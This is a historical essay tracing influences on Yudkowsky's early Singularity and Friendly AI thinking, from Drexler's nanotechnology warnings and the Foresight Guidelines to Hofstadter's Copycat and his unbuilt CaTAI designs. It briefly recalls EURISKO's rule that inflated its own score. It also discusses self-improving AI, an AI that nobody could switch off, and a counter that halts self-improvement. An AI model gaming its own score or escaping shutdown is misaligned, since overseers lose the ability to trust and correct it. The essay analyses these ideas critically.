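Yudkowsky accepted something similar in his message of 7 September 1998 describing his conversion to the Singularity. He wrote that humanity is certain to die within a billion years, and that some generation will have to choose between Singularity and extinction. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater".

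Yudkowsky's image of birth is close to Moravec's, but his reasoning is different. Moravec valued the machines as descendants who would carry on human culture. Yudkowsky cared whether life has a meaning that greater minds could serve, and he was prepared to find that serving it did not require anything human to survive. Moravec's machines beat people in competition, whereas the danger Yudkowsky saw was that Powers might use up humans for the sake of efficiency, without regarding them as a threat.

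This likeness probably reflects a weak debt to Moravec. He was a hero to many on the Extropians list, so Yudkowsky very likely knew that Moravec looked forward to machine successors. But in the message Yudkowsky credits Vinge and Regis, and says his philosophy had forced him to accept death against his wishes.

Moravec's argument from growth is a precedent for Yudkowsky's case for going ahead, but nothing connects the two. They also justify different amounts of haste. The dangers Moravec cited, asteroids and deadly plagues, are rare enough that a culture could wait a century before building intelligent machines with little loss. Yudkowsky feared nanotechnological war, which he thought could come within about fifteen years.

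## Drexler, the Foresight Institute and the dangers of nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnological war goes back to Eric Drexler, an American engineer who proposed machines that build objects molecule by molecule. Drexler described the promise and danger of such machines in a 1986 book for general readers. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the public for the technology.

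Yudkowsky acknowledged his debt to Drexler in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he wrote that he had been living with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven, and that "my aspiration is to be the Drexler of transhuman AI". He was about that age when Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken* appeared, so he probably met Drexler's ideas there before he read Drexler. He misremembered the date of Drexler's book as 1984, but in 2001 he credited it with a specific worry, that beings able to copy themselves at enormous speed could breed themselves into poverty.

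### The argument of *Engines of Creation*

Drexler began *Engines of Creation* with the observation that coal and diamond, or cancer and healthy tissue, differ in the arrangement of their atoms. Industry moves atoms in bulk, but living cells handle them molecule by molecule. A ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and builds the matching protein. Drexler took this as proof that programmable molecular machines are possible. He expected engineers to design new proteins first, use them to make better tools, and eventually build an "assembler", a machine that could join molecules in almost any arrangement that chemistry allows.

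An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined a self-copying machine of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, so it needs 1,000 seconds to make a copy. If every copy does the same, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches about 69 billion in ten hours. Within two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, if they had enough raw materials.

Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a danger that became known as grey goo. He thought careful designers could avoid such accidents, and he worried at least as much about people who would build dangerous machines on purpose. The first state to have assemblers could produce new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, so each state has a reason to hurry.

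Drexler thought AI would speed up the race because he expected computers to take over engineering design. He argued that a program could be brilliant at engineering without understanding people. He estimated that a brain-like machine built by assemblers could think about a million times faster than a human, and so do a year of design work in half a minute. He also expected assemblers to build better computers, which would then design better assemblers.

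The chapter on automated engineering in Drexler's book also describes Lenat's EURISKO, including the rule that inflated its own score. The book could easily have been one of the secondhand accounts through which Yudkowsky first learned of the program, although people tracing the origins of seed AI more often mention I. J. Good and Vinge.

Drexler considered several ways of stopping this work and rejected them. He argued that scientists who refused to do it would leave it to others, and that a country that banned the research would give its rivals the lead. A worldwide treaty would have to cover much of chemistry, biology and computing, which lead towards assemblers but also have good uses, and inspectors could not watch every small laboratory. Enforcing a ban by force would mean dominating the world. He concluded that people can do little to slow technology down, and should try to see further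 ahead and steer it.

Drexler wanted the democracies to cooperate, keep their lead and use it to build "active shields", swarms of microscopic machines that would destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Built-in limits would stop anyone from using the shields to attack. Meanwhile, the public would have "limited assemblers". As the Foresight-hosted *Safety Accidents and Abuse* explains, these would make only approved products, but so cheaply that few people would need to break the rules to get what they wanted.

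The shields are the weakest part of Drexler's scheme. They must recognise attackers that nobody has seen before, without ever mistaking natural life, such as a forest, for an attacker. The computer scientist Bill Joy later objected that a shield might turn on the biosphere, like an immune system attacking its own body. A contributor to Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the idea "seemingly suicidal", but admitted that his own alternative was also insane in its way. The scheme also depends on defenders with a head start staying ahead of attackers, and nobody knows whether they could.

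### The Foresight Guidelines and Freitas's calculation

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle trace the discussion of safeguards from Drexler's book to a workshop that Foresight sponsored in 1999. That workshop produced the Foresight Guidelines, voluntary rules for developers. Under the guidelines, nobody should build a replicator that can copy itself in the wild. One way to prevent this is to make the replicator depend on a "vitamin" that does not occur in nature.

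The Guidelines also tell designers to encrypt the blueprint a replicator carries, so that any copying error scrambles all of it and the faulty copy does not work. A replicator will sometimes copy its blueprint wrongly, and without encryption a small error might produce a slightly different machine that still works. Natural selection could then favour the variants that spread best.

Such rules protect well against accidents but not against malice. Ray Kurzweil made this point in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, arguing that safeguards in commercial devices do not remove the threat and that the world would also need an immune system.

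In 2000 Freitas calculated how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere. Rearranging the atoms of living matter takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram on his assumptions, and that energy ends up as heat, so replicators that work twice as fast give off heat twice as fast. He found that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take about 20 months, and that faster ones would be easier for satellites to spot. Defenders would therefore probably have time to respond. He still recommended a moratorium on building artificial life in hardware.

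Freitas's estimate is reassuring if an outbreak starts in one place and grows. Kurzweil described a worse case, in which replicators first spread thinly through the world's living matter and then multiply everywhere. In that case, the heat might come too late to be a useful warning.

### The race between AI and nanotechnology

By May 2000 Yudkowsky was a Senior Associate of Foresight, a title it gave to people who pledged regular donations. Yudkowsky (2000) announced the new version of his design in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* and wrote that he would take the text to Foresight's meeting if he could print it out. So the nanotechnology community was one of the first audiences for his theory of seed AI, and he had already built his plans around that community's fears.

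*The Plan to Singularity* presents AI as the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology as the technology most likely to exterminate humanity. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," Yudkowsky wrote. His case depends on when nanotechnology arrives, what happens then, and whether anyone can build an AI sooner.

Yudkowsky dated technologies by what he called CRNS time, for "current rate, no Singularity", meaning when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and no other technology arrived first and sped it up. Drexler had predicted nanotechnology for 2015 in a 1995 article in *Wired*. Yudkowsky first put the midpoint at 2012, with a 95 per cent chance that it would come between 2002 and 2020, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investment. AI was due in 2020, so nanotechnology would come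 first unless somebody accelerated AI.

These dates are the least reliable part of the argument. Yudkowsky interpolated them from experts' guesses and did not explain most of them. Nobody has yet built an assembler of the kind Drexler described, so the true date lies outside Yudkowsky's 95 per cent range. Brad Templeton reported in *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* that he and his colleagues at Foresight had begun to discourage self-replicating designs, although Kurzweil told him that defenders would still need them.

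Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to nuclear war, nanotechnological war or something worse. He reasoned that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war less likely, and that nanoweapons lack them. He said he had been convinced by sources including a discussion on the Extropians list and Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a Foresight conference. But he admitted that he found it hard to visualise the steps by which the world would fall into chaos. This is a serious gap, because the deadline for everything else depends on this argument.

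Gubrud's paper also fits Yudkowsky's conclusion less well than Yudkowsky suggested. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories, or military production run by "artificial general intelligence", would undo the stalemate that nuclear weapons had produced. His remedy was arms control with international verification. Yudkowsky accepted the warning about nanotechnology but proposed to win the race with AI, the other technology Gubrud had warned about.

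Yudkowsky justified the choice with a theory of decisions that he called navigation. An action *A* makes each possible future *F* more or less likely, and its value is

*V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*F* | *A*) × *V*(*F*).

In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to the Singularity with 50 per cent. Another leads to war with 20 per cent and to the Singularity with 45 per cent. If the Singularity is worth *s* and war costs *w*, the second action is better when

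0.45*s* − 0.20*w* > 0.50*s* − 0.30*w*,

which means when *w* is more than half of *s*. Yudkowsky said he had never used the arithmetic itself, only rules of thumb derived from it. One was to look at how far an action shifts the probabilities. On this ground he told people who preferred uploading not to sabotage AI, because a fight between the two camps would make both less likely and war more likely. He also wrote that humanity could not afford to be "picky" about what kind of Singularity it got.

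The third premise was that AI is easy to speed up. Yudkowsky thought that programmers and money could bring it forward from 2020 to 2010, or even 2005, but that nothing could bring uploading forward from 2040 in time. He had little evidence about how much investment would speed up AI, and the project he had in mind had not started.

Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology arriving first. Volunteers could design "survival stations" in space beforehand, so that some humans would be living away from the danger. He took both the method and the term "design ahead" from Drexler, who had used the term for planning devices that engineers do not yet have the tools to build. Yudkowsky's favourite fallback was to design ahead a crude seed AI that would make up for its stupidity by running on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The Singularity could then follow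 soon after the first of these computers.

### Which danger to face first

By 2001 Yudkowsky cared a great deal about which kind of AI arrived. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he still argued that AI should come before nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI would do much more to make nanotechnology safe than safe nanotechnology would do for AI. In his view, AI is the only powerful technology that can have a conscience. A Friendly AI working in nanotechnology could refuse to develop weapons and could develop "Immunity systems", which are much the same as active shields.

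The comparison is easier to check with symbols, though he did not use any here. Let *a* be the chance that AI ends in disaster if it comes first, and suppose that a Friendly AI removes the danger from nanotechnology entirely. Let *n* be the chance of disaster from nanotechnology if that comes first, and *b* the chance that AI then ends in disaster anyway, in a world that has survived nanotechnology. The total risks are

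AI first: *a*

nanotechnology first: *n* + (1 − *n*)*b*.

If delay doesn't make AI safer, so that *b* is at least as large as *a*, then facing AI first is always better. Suppose *n* is 30 per cent, the figure from his example, and *a* is 50 per cent, the chance he had given in 1999 that superintelligence would not be benevolent. The risk is then 50 per cent with AI first and, if *b* is also 50 per cent, 65 per cent with nanotechnology first. Nanotechnology first is safer only if the delay lowers *b* below about 29 per cent.

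So the argument depends on whether the extra time would make AI safer. Yudkowsky thought it would make AI more dangerous, because computing power would keep growing. Nanotechnology would add to the danger. He wrote in a footnote that a roughly human-level AI with a nanocomputer amounts to a superintelligence. By this reasoning, his own 1999 fallback plan, a crude AI that relies on brute force from nanocomputers, is among the most dangerous ways to reach the Singularity.

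The assumption that a Friendly AI removes the danger from nanotechnology holds if the AI becomes a Sysop. If Friendly AIs are merely citizens or employees, other engineers can still build the weapons that the AIs refuse to work on. Yudkowsky thought their presence would still calm the world considerably, but this is a much smaller benefit.

### An AI with its own nanotechnology

Yudkowsky expected that if AI came first, it would develop nanotechnology soon afterwards. He told designers to assume in any case that a Friendly AI would have powerful nanotechnology of its own, that nobody would be able to switch it off and that it would not need human cooperation. An engineer designing a toll bridge similarly assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. An AI that stays Friendly with that much power and independence can probably also run a city's traffic lights safely,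 but an AI that is safe running traffic lights may not stay Friendly with that much power.

This is sound advice whether or not the AI would really get such technology, but Yudkowsky also believed that it would, for a reason close to Drexler's. In 1986 Drexler pointed out that genetic engineers could already make cells produce any protein they could design, but lacked a way to design chains of amino acids that fold into the right shape. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI able to solve the protein folding problem would have nanotechnology as soon as one commercial laboratory had made the DNA and another had turned it into protein.

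Drexler had defined the problem more carefully. He distinguished the scientist's task of predicting how natural proteins fold from the engineer's task of designing proteins that fold predictably, and thought the second might be easier. Either task is only one part of designing a working assembler. Since 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately, but no one has built an assembler. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that a superintelligence could design the whole machine and get it nearly right without years of experiments. That is possible. Yudkowsky did not think his case needed nanotechnology, since he considered a smarter-than-human mind enormously powerful even without it.

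### Joy's proposal and Yudkowsky's answer

In April 2000 Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an article in *Wired* titled "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He had read Drexler years earlier, and when he reread him he was dismayed at how little he had remembered of the dangers. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves and might let small groups cause enormous destruction with knowledge alone. He proposed "relinquishment", in which humanity would stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge, and cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as an encouraging example.

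Yudkowsky objected first to Joy's use of "we". He argued that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. At most, he thought, the United States and many other countries might ban AI, but growing computing power would bring it within reach of countries outside the ban, and eventually of a lone hacker. He asked anyone who thought they could stop the growth of computing to abolish nuclear weapons first, as a test case.

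He allowed that relinquishment might work for some technologies. Cloning affects society only if many people use it, so a backlash that kept it rare and expensive could be enough. AI and nanotechnology are different because a single success anywhere would change the world. A ban could only delay that first success, which would then probably go to someone who ignored the ban and cared less about safety.

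Yudkowsky's nuclear example sets too demanding a test. Governments have not abolished nuclear weapons, but treaties and inspections have helped to keep the number of countries that have them small. Making advanced chips takes rare and costly factories, which inspectors could find more easily than a hacker in a basement. Controls might therefore slow the growth of computing power without stopping it, and the delay could be worthwhile if it were used for work on Friendliness. Joy's example, the treaty banning biological weapons, supports Yudkowsky better, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret programme to make them.

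Yudkowsky also thought relinquishment appealed to people because they want to run from a terrible risk, even into a worse one. He compared accepting a 20 per cent risk of extinction with a plan that offers a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk. The second plan carries an 85.5 per cent risk of extinction, but he thought some people would prefer it because it offers a chance of complete safety. The arithmetic is right, but a supporter of relinquishment would dispute the probabilities.

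John Seely Brown, who had written with Lenat about EURISKO, and Paul Duguid replied to Joy differently. In *The Invisible Future* they recalled that *Wired* had spent most of a decade celebrating technology as if its inherent logic would determine where society goes. Yudkowsky's answer to Joy rests partly on a similar belief. He expected computing power to keep rising whatever people decided, and he treated the order in which technologies arrive as the only thing people could influence.

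### Why he thought the law could not check Friendliness

Regulation is milder than relinquishment, but Yudkowsky opposed it too. He expected the most advanced AI projects to have the most capable researchers, who would also be the most likely to understand Friendliness. He thought a committee would enforce whatever sounded most plausible to its members. Every proposal he had heard was for some "unbreakable" restraint like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he believed such restraints would fail. In his view, a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it would hinder all the others.

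In his most original argument, Yudkowsky compared Friendliness with the Foresight Guidelines. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a replicator's blueprint is encrypted. Some features of a Friendly AI project can also be verified, though with more difficulty. But nobody can verify that the programmers have been honest with themselves when they explain their reasons to the AI, or that they and the AI treat each other as being on the same side. Yudkowsky compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring programmers to write modular code, in which each part does a separate job. Programmers who understand modularity will write that way anyway, and the rest can only produce code that looks modular. He concluded that no law could be checkable in court and also guarantee a Friendly AI.

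This is a good argument against a law meant to guarantee safety, but few laws are. Encrypting a blueprint doesn't guarantee safe nanotechnology either, since an attacker can leave the encryption out. A law could still require simple precautions that lower the risk, and Yudkowsky described one himself. He wanted every self-improving program to count its improvements, and to stop improving and call the programmers after too many without their approval. If the program normally made 1,000 improvements a day, the limit would be 50,000. An inspector could look for such a counter about as easily as for an encrypted blueprint. He called the counter only a makeshift safeguard, and expected a mature AI to need reasons for slowing down that it accepted itself.

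Drexler and Yudkowsky agreed that bans fail because competitors will not all comply, and that it is better to influence the direction of technology than to try to stop it. Both points appear in *Engines of Creation*, so Yudkowsky probably took them from there. But Drexler wanted governments to use their lead to build defences and to control which assemblers the public could have. Yudkowsky proposed "selective support", in which people who want one technology to arrive before another work on it or fund it. He argued that this helps from the first supporter onward, whereas a ban does no good until there is enough political power to enforce it.

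Yudkowsky copied Foresight's voluntary approach. In June 2001, a year after Foresight published a version of its own guidelines, the Singularity Institute issued guidelines together with *Creating Friendly AI*. These were recommendations to developers, and Yudkowsky hoped that informal pressure from people who understood the theory would make other projects follow them.

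## Hofstadter's Copycat and the early designs for a general AI

The Singularity Institute's guidelines assumed an AI that forms concepts, reasons with them and understands its own goals. Yudkowsky had been designing such an AI since 1998, first in CaTAI and then in GISAI. Copycat, which solves small puzzles about strings of letters, was one of the few working programs he could draw on. He mentions it in *The Plan to Singularity* and GISAI.

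Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), started the Copycat project in 1983 and developed the program with his student Melanie Mitchell. They wanted to find out how people stretch a concept to fit a new situation.

### The puzzles

If *abc* changes to *abd*, how should *ijk* change? Almost everyone answers *ijl*, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Someone could also answer *ijd*, on the rule "replace the last letter with *d*", or leave *ijk* alone, on the rule "replace every *c* with *d*". Nothing in the puzzle rules these answers out, but even people who suggest them find them less convincing.

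Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995), in *The Copycat Project*, give a harder case. If *aabc* changes to *aabd*, what should *ijkk* change to? Applying the first rule literally gives *ijkl*, which ignores the doubled *k*. Most people treat the two *k*s as a unit and prefer *ijll*. A few also take account of the doubled *a*, matching *aa* at the left of one string with *kk* at the right of the other, and so *c* with *i*. Since they now read the second string backwards, they also run the alphabet backwards and change *i* to the letter before it, giving *hjkk*.

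Hofstadter and Mitchell call these changes of description slippages. "Letter" slips to "group of letters", "rightmost" to "leftmost", and "successor" to "predecessor". A concept should slip only when something in the puzzle puts pressure on it. Without the doubled letters, there is no reason to read *ijk* backwards, so the answer *hjk* would be bizarre.

Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell chose letters for Copycat because the domain is small enough to make the program's mechanism easy to see. They meant "successor" to stand for any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and claimed that the program's methods did not depend on the alphabet.

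### How the program works

Copycat keeps about 60 permanent concepts in a network called the Slipnet, including the letters, "leftmost", "successor", "group" and "opposite". A concept's activation rises when the program finds an example of it, spreads to related concepts and then decays. A shorter link between two concepts makes a slippage from one to the other more likely. Link lengths change during a run. For example, the link between "leftmost" and "rightmost" shortens when "opposite" is active. Each concept also has a fixed depth, which Hofstadter and Mitchell set by hand. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter *a*, and deeper concepts have more influence once the program has found them.

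The Workspace holds the strings and everything the program builds on them, such as links between neighbouring letters, groups of letters, and correspondences between strings.

Copycat builds its readings of a puzzle with codelets, small pieces of code that each do one job. One codelet might find that *b* follows *a* in the alphabet, and another might then turn this into a link. A codelet that finds something promising launches a successor and gives it an urgency. Waiting codelets sit in a pool called the Coderack, and the program picks the next one at random, favouring the urgent ones. No central routine controls the process. Many readings of the puzzle develop side by side, and the promising ones develop faster.

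The last part is the temperature, a number from 0 to 100 that measures how disorganised the program's reading of the puzzle is. It starts at 100 and falls as good structures accumulate. It also controls how random the program's choices are. Suppose that two codelets have urgencies of 2 and 1, and that the program picks the more urgent one with probability

2ᵖ / (2ᵖ + 1),

where *p* grows as the temperature falls. At *p* = 1 the urgent codelet wins 67 per cent of the time, and at *p* = 5 it wins 97 per cent. The exact formula in Copycat is different, but the effect is the same. Early on, the program has little evidence and explores widely. Later it mostly follows the reading it has built.

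Engineers were already using simulated annealing, a technique for searching for good solutions by lowering a temperature on a schedule fixed in advance. In Copycat, the temperature depends on how well the current reading fits, so it can rise again when something goes wrong.

### A run on xyz

*The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, a 1989 conference paper by Mitchell and Hofstadter, describes one run of Copycat on this puzzle: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *xyz* change to? Many people answer *xya*, but Copycat's alphabet does not wrap around, so *z* has no successor.

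Codelets first link the neighbouring letters in each string and match *c* with *z*, because both are rightmost. The temperature drops to 76 and then to 71. Soon the program has grouped each string as a sequence running forwards through the alphabet and matched the letters in order, and the temperature is almost zero. The program keeps the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" unchanged for the new string, but cannot carry it out.

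The temperature jumps back to 100, so codelets can break up structures that had seemed settled. Because *z* caused the failure, the concept Z becomes highly active. Activation spreads to "last letter of the alphabet" and from there to "first letter of the alphabet", neither of which had mattered before. A codelet then proposes matching the *a* in *abc* with the *z* in *xyz*. The match requires two slippages, from leftmost to rightmost and from first to last. On most runs the match never forms or soon breaks, but on this run it survives.

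Because of that match, the *c* now corresponds to the *x*, and codelets rebuild *xyz* as a sequence that starts at *z* and goes backwards. The temperature falls to 60 and keeps falling. In the rule, "rightmost" changes to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". The new rule is "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives the answer *wyz*.

Copycat rarely found this answer at the time. It more often produced *xyd*, *yyz* or an unchanged *xyz*. Mitchell's *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001) gives figures for another puzzle, in which *abc* changes to *abd* and the program has to change *mrrjjj* in the same way. The letter groups in *mrrjjj* have lengths 1, 2 and 3, so the clever answer is *mrrjjjj*, with lengths 1, 2 and 4. In 1,000 runs the program gave that answer 42 times and the more obvious *mrrkkk* 705 times. The average final temperature was 21 for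 the clever answer and 43 for the obvious one, so temperature did distinguish the better answer even though the program seldom produced it.

Copycat also has limits that matter for anyone who wants to build a general mind from similar parts. Its programmers supplied every concept. It starts each puzzle from the same state, so it learns nothing from one to the next. Mitchell wrote that nobody had yet shown that such a system would work with many more concepts, and that Copycat could not monitor what it was doing. The group later tried to add this ability.

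### Modules and a shared model

The 1998 draft of CaTAI is more ambitious. Its headings cover "domdules" (Yudkowsky's word for domain modules), a world-model that integrates them, symbols and memory, "Self-awareness and will", and causality and goals. Yudkowsky called the AI Elisson.

Yudkowsky briefly explained domdules in *The Plan to Singularity*. A domdule lets the AI represent, notice, understand and invent things in one domain, the same four abilities he wanted it to have for source code. A programmer who wanted an AI to analyse cash flow would write a cash-flow domdule and connect it to general domdules for causes, similarities and goals. If the AI had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it could look for them in the company's accounts after some practice.

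In Yudkowsky's design, codelets do the noticing. They go over the data and mark simple facts, such as a similarity, a sequence in time or a small prediction. Yudkowsky took the word from Hofstadter's group and credited Copycat by name, but he borrowed the least distinctive feature of codelets. In Copycat, they compete to build rival readings, and the program reaches its answers mainly through this competition, steered by the temperature. In Chrystalyn, the simpler AI that Yudkowsky planned to build before Elisson, a programmer would simply write functions whose meaning was plain to any human reader.

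The world-model probably derives from Copycat's Workspace, which resembles the shared "blackboard" of Hearsay II, a speech-recognition program of the 1970s. In each, specialised processes contribute to a common picture. The link to Copycat is uncertain because the idea was also available elsewhere.

Yudkowsky knew that joining the domdules would be difficult. He suspected that in the first version, two domdules would work together only if the designer of one knew about the other. With 10 domdules there are 45 pairs to consider, and with 100 there are 4,950. He proposed connecting them through a general domdule, such as the one for causes, so that each new domdule would need only one connection. This works only if the general domdule can express everything one domdule needs from another, and he left open how well it would work.

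The idea of a mind made of specialised parts was common in the 1990s. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that natural selection had equipped people with many separate mechanisms for particular problems, rather than one general-purpose learner. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) places his whole theory within their "Integrated Causal Model". He acknowledges their influence there, but their influence on the domdules of 1998 is only probable.

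### A sense for code

The most original part of Yudkowsky's design is the "codic cortex", a sense for source code. In *The Plan to Singularity* it is the domdule for code, so it includes both understanding and inventing programs. A few days after he released CaTAI 2.0a in May 2000, members of the Extropians list asked him what counted as a codic cortex, and he defined it much more narrowly.

Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *What is a codic cortex?* that the analogy with the brain's visual cortex was exact. Vision detects an edge before anybody thinks about what a sharp edge is good for. The codic cortex would likewise pick out low-level features of a program, then larger ones, perhaps even a quality like elegance, without having elegance as a goal. Higher layers would write code and understand its purpose.

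One of his examples is a pointer, a value that tells a program where to find some data. A null pointer points to no data, and following one usually crashes the program. A human programmer reads line by line and has to work out whether a pointer might be null, but the AI would perceive a missing null check directly, as people perceive an edge. Yudkowsky suggested running each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to build a statistical picture of what the line does.

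Like human vision, this sense would be useful but fallible. If a line goes wrong on one input in a million, a thousand random inputs have about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it. The special inputs help only if somebody has guessed where the error is. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, so any sense for code must miss some things.

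Yudkowsky did not count an optimising compiler, which does some of the same work but is not part of a larger mind that forms concepts from it. He also did not count Deep Blue, which examines each chess position in its search but does not detect features that recur across thousands of them. Kasparov has no special sense for chess either, but he uses ordinary vision and powerful concepts. Yudkowsky concluded more generally that if programmers write the higher layers directly as code, those layers will never be flexible.

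In this version, only perception is specialised and thinking is general. That is closer to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view than to Cosmides and Tooby's. In 1983 Fodor described the senses and language as modules, but not central reasoning, whereas Cosmides and Tooby's modules do much of the reasoning. Fodor is a precedent, but there is no sign that Yudkowsky was following him. Yudkowsky already had a model for the stages of perception in David Marr's work on vision, which he had praised to O'Regan in 1999. Applying that model to code seems to have been his own idea.

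He left most of the details open. *Sensory modality for code*, a later LessWrong post inspired by "Levels", tries to work out what the phrase means. It starts with a much simpler case, a camera that tracks the ball and the robots in a game of robot football.

### Concepts, thoughts and deliberation

CaTAI 2.0a and GISAI put layers of thinking on top of the senses. The August 2001 message *Milestones for GISAI* gives the clearest account of how Yudkowsky meant to build them.

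Programmers would first get the parts to work separately, then make them produce one "choreographed" thought. They would decide the thought in advance and set up the machinery to produce it, without writing any special code for that thought.

Symbols, which GISAI also calls concepts, come next. Yudkowsky's example is "three billiard balls". The AI remembers an example of three balls and tests whether the balls in front of it pair off with the remembered ones, with none left over. It can also use the symbol to put three balls into an imagined scene. The programmers would then move on to "three sets of four billiard balls", and later to "three", "four" and "number". To test whether the AI could form concepts for itself, they would delete "three" and see if the AI formed it again in a simulated world where the concept was obvious and useful.

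In Yudkowsky's design, thoughts are combinations of symbols. The AI's first thoughts would be fixed patterns with gaps to fill, later ones would resemble very simple sentences, and eventually it could combine symbols as freely as people combine words. Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts in which each one changes the imagined scene and the new scene prompts the next thought. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI partway through these stages could learn tic-tac-toe. At a lower level, heuristics would keep improving heuristics, as in EURISKO.

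The pairing test resembles Copycat's correspondences between strings. The idea that concepts work by fitting examples to situations, rather than by definition, runs through all of Hofstadter's work. Yudkowsky probably drew on Hofstadter for both. But Copycat could not help with the step he considered extremely difficult, in which an AI arrives at "number" unaided, because Copycat never forms a new concept. The layering of code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation seems to be Yudkowsky's own arrangement of mostly familiar parts.

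Reflection, in which the AI thinks about its own thinking, probably owes something to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The book is about how meaning and a sense of self could arise from parts that have neither. Hofstadter's main example is Kurt Gödel's proof that statements about numbers can encode statements about themselves. He also invents an ant colony that holds conversations although no ant understands a word. In a list of recommendations on his old website, Yudkowsky ranked the book above everything else he had read. EURISKO, whose rules worked on other rules, is an equally plausible source, and a more practical one.

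| Part of the design | Nearest source | Strength of the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Modules for separate domains | The modular mind of evolutionary psychology | Probable in 1998, stated in 2002 |
| Codelets that mark simple facts | Copycat | Stated |
| World-model that joins the modules | Copycat's Workspace | Probable |
| Concepts that work by matching examples | Copycat and Hofstadter's other work | Probable |
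| Sense for code | Marr's account of vision | Model stated, use for code apparently his own |
| Layers of thoughts and deliberation | None found | Apparently his own |
| Reflection | *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and EURISKO | Probable |
| Analysis of causes and goals | None found for the design as a whole | Unclear |

### What he rejected

Yudkowsky opposes two approaches in the 1998 draft under the heading "Grounding (vs. symbols and stochastics)". Symbolic AI, the older school, represents knowledge as labels and rules. Such a program may store the fact that a cat is an animal without being able to recognise a cat. Yudkowsky's answer is his billiard-ball symbol, which means something to the AI because the AI can use it to recognise or imagine three balls.

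The other opposing school was the statistical approach, which includes neural networks, made of many simple units whose connections a programmer adjusts by training the network on examples. Yudkowsky's complaint about theories built on a few simple principles applied to both schools. Some researchers expected to need only a lot of knowledge in addition to those principles, which fits projects like Lenat's Cyc, and others only a lot of hardware, which fits neural networks.

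Yudkowsky was not against learning as such. He told the Extropians list in June 2000 that the purpose of CaTAI was to break intelligence down into functions, so that programmers would "actually *know what we're doing*" as they wrote each line. The method was neutral on which layers the programmers wrote and which the AI learned. His position here was close to that of Hofstadter and Mitchell, who described Copycat as neither symbolic nor connectionist (based on neural networks).

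The later history of AI has counted against Yudkowsky here. The programs that now write code are neural networks that companies trained on enormous amounts of text, using a fairly simple method and a lot of hardware, and nobody designed a separate sense for code. Yudkowsky never said that learning could not produce the layers, so one can still defend his description of their functions, but not his claim that builders would need that description to succeed.

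### "Levels of Organization" and his later view

Yudkowsky announced CaTAI 2.0a in May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In an April 2001 note at the head of *The Plan to Singularity*, he still credited CaTAI with a better understanding of seed AI.

"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" (2002) is the final version of the theory. It keeps the five layers, links them to neuroscience, cognitive psychology and evolution, and ends with seed AI. By then the claim had become more modest. The Foresight Institute's release notice, *Singularity Institute releases Levels of Organization*, presents the paper as the Singularity Institute's "shot at the problem".

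The paper appeared five years later in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), a collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who wanted to bring together work aimed directly at general intelligence. They wrote in the preface that no chapter was presented as a complete solution.

Yudkowsky's later view of the design must be partly inferred. His website disowns everything he wrote up to 2001, which includes both versions of CaTAI and GISAI but not the slightly later "Levels". In 2013 he wrote that nobody's understanding of how hard it is to improve a mind matched Fermi's understanding of his reactor. A sound theory of how to build a self-improving mind should have provided some understanding of that difficulty, so he can hardly have thought that "Levels" supplied one.

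### What the design is worth to Friendly AI

No version of the design led to a working system. Yudkowsky admitted in *The Plan to Singularity* that Chrystalyn was "simply an idea" and that turning it into a design would take at least a month of thought. Flare, the programming language he wanted for the project, existed as more than 500K of notes. There is no record of a program that reached even the tic-tac-toe stage.

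Copycat is a much smaller achievement than the one Yudkowsky had in mind, but its developers could run it, count its answers and see where it failed. Nobody had run the designs in CaTAI and GISAI, so they were weak evidence about minds, and nobody could find out which parts were wrong, which were missing and which an AI could do without. In the message about milestones, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew how to build many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but not whether they were necessary. He had no experimental evidence that they were sufficient either.

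This removes most of the support for one part of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI argument, his expectation that an AI would be unusually good at improving itself, because that expectation relied heavily on the codic cortex. It does not affect his argument that a mind built from scratch need not share human motives, which would apply to an AI of any design.

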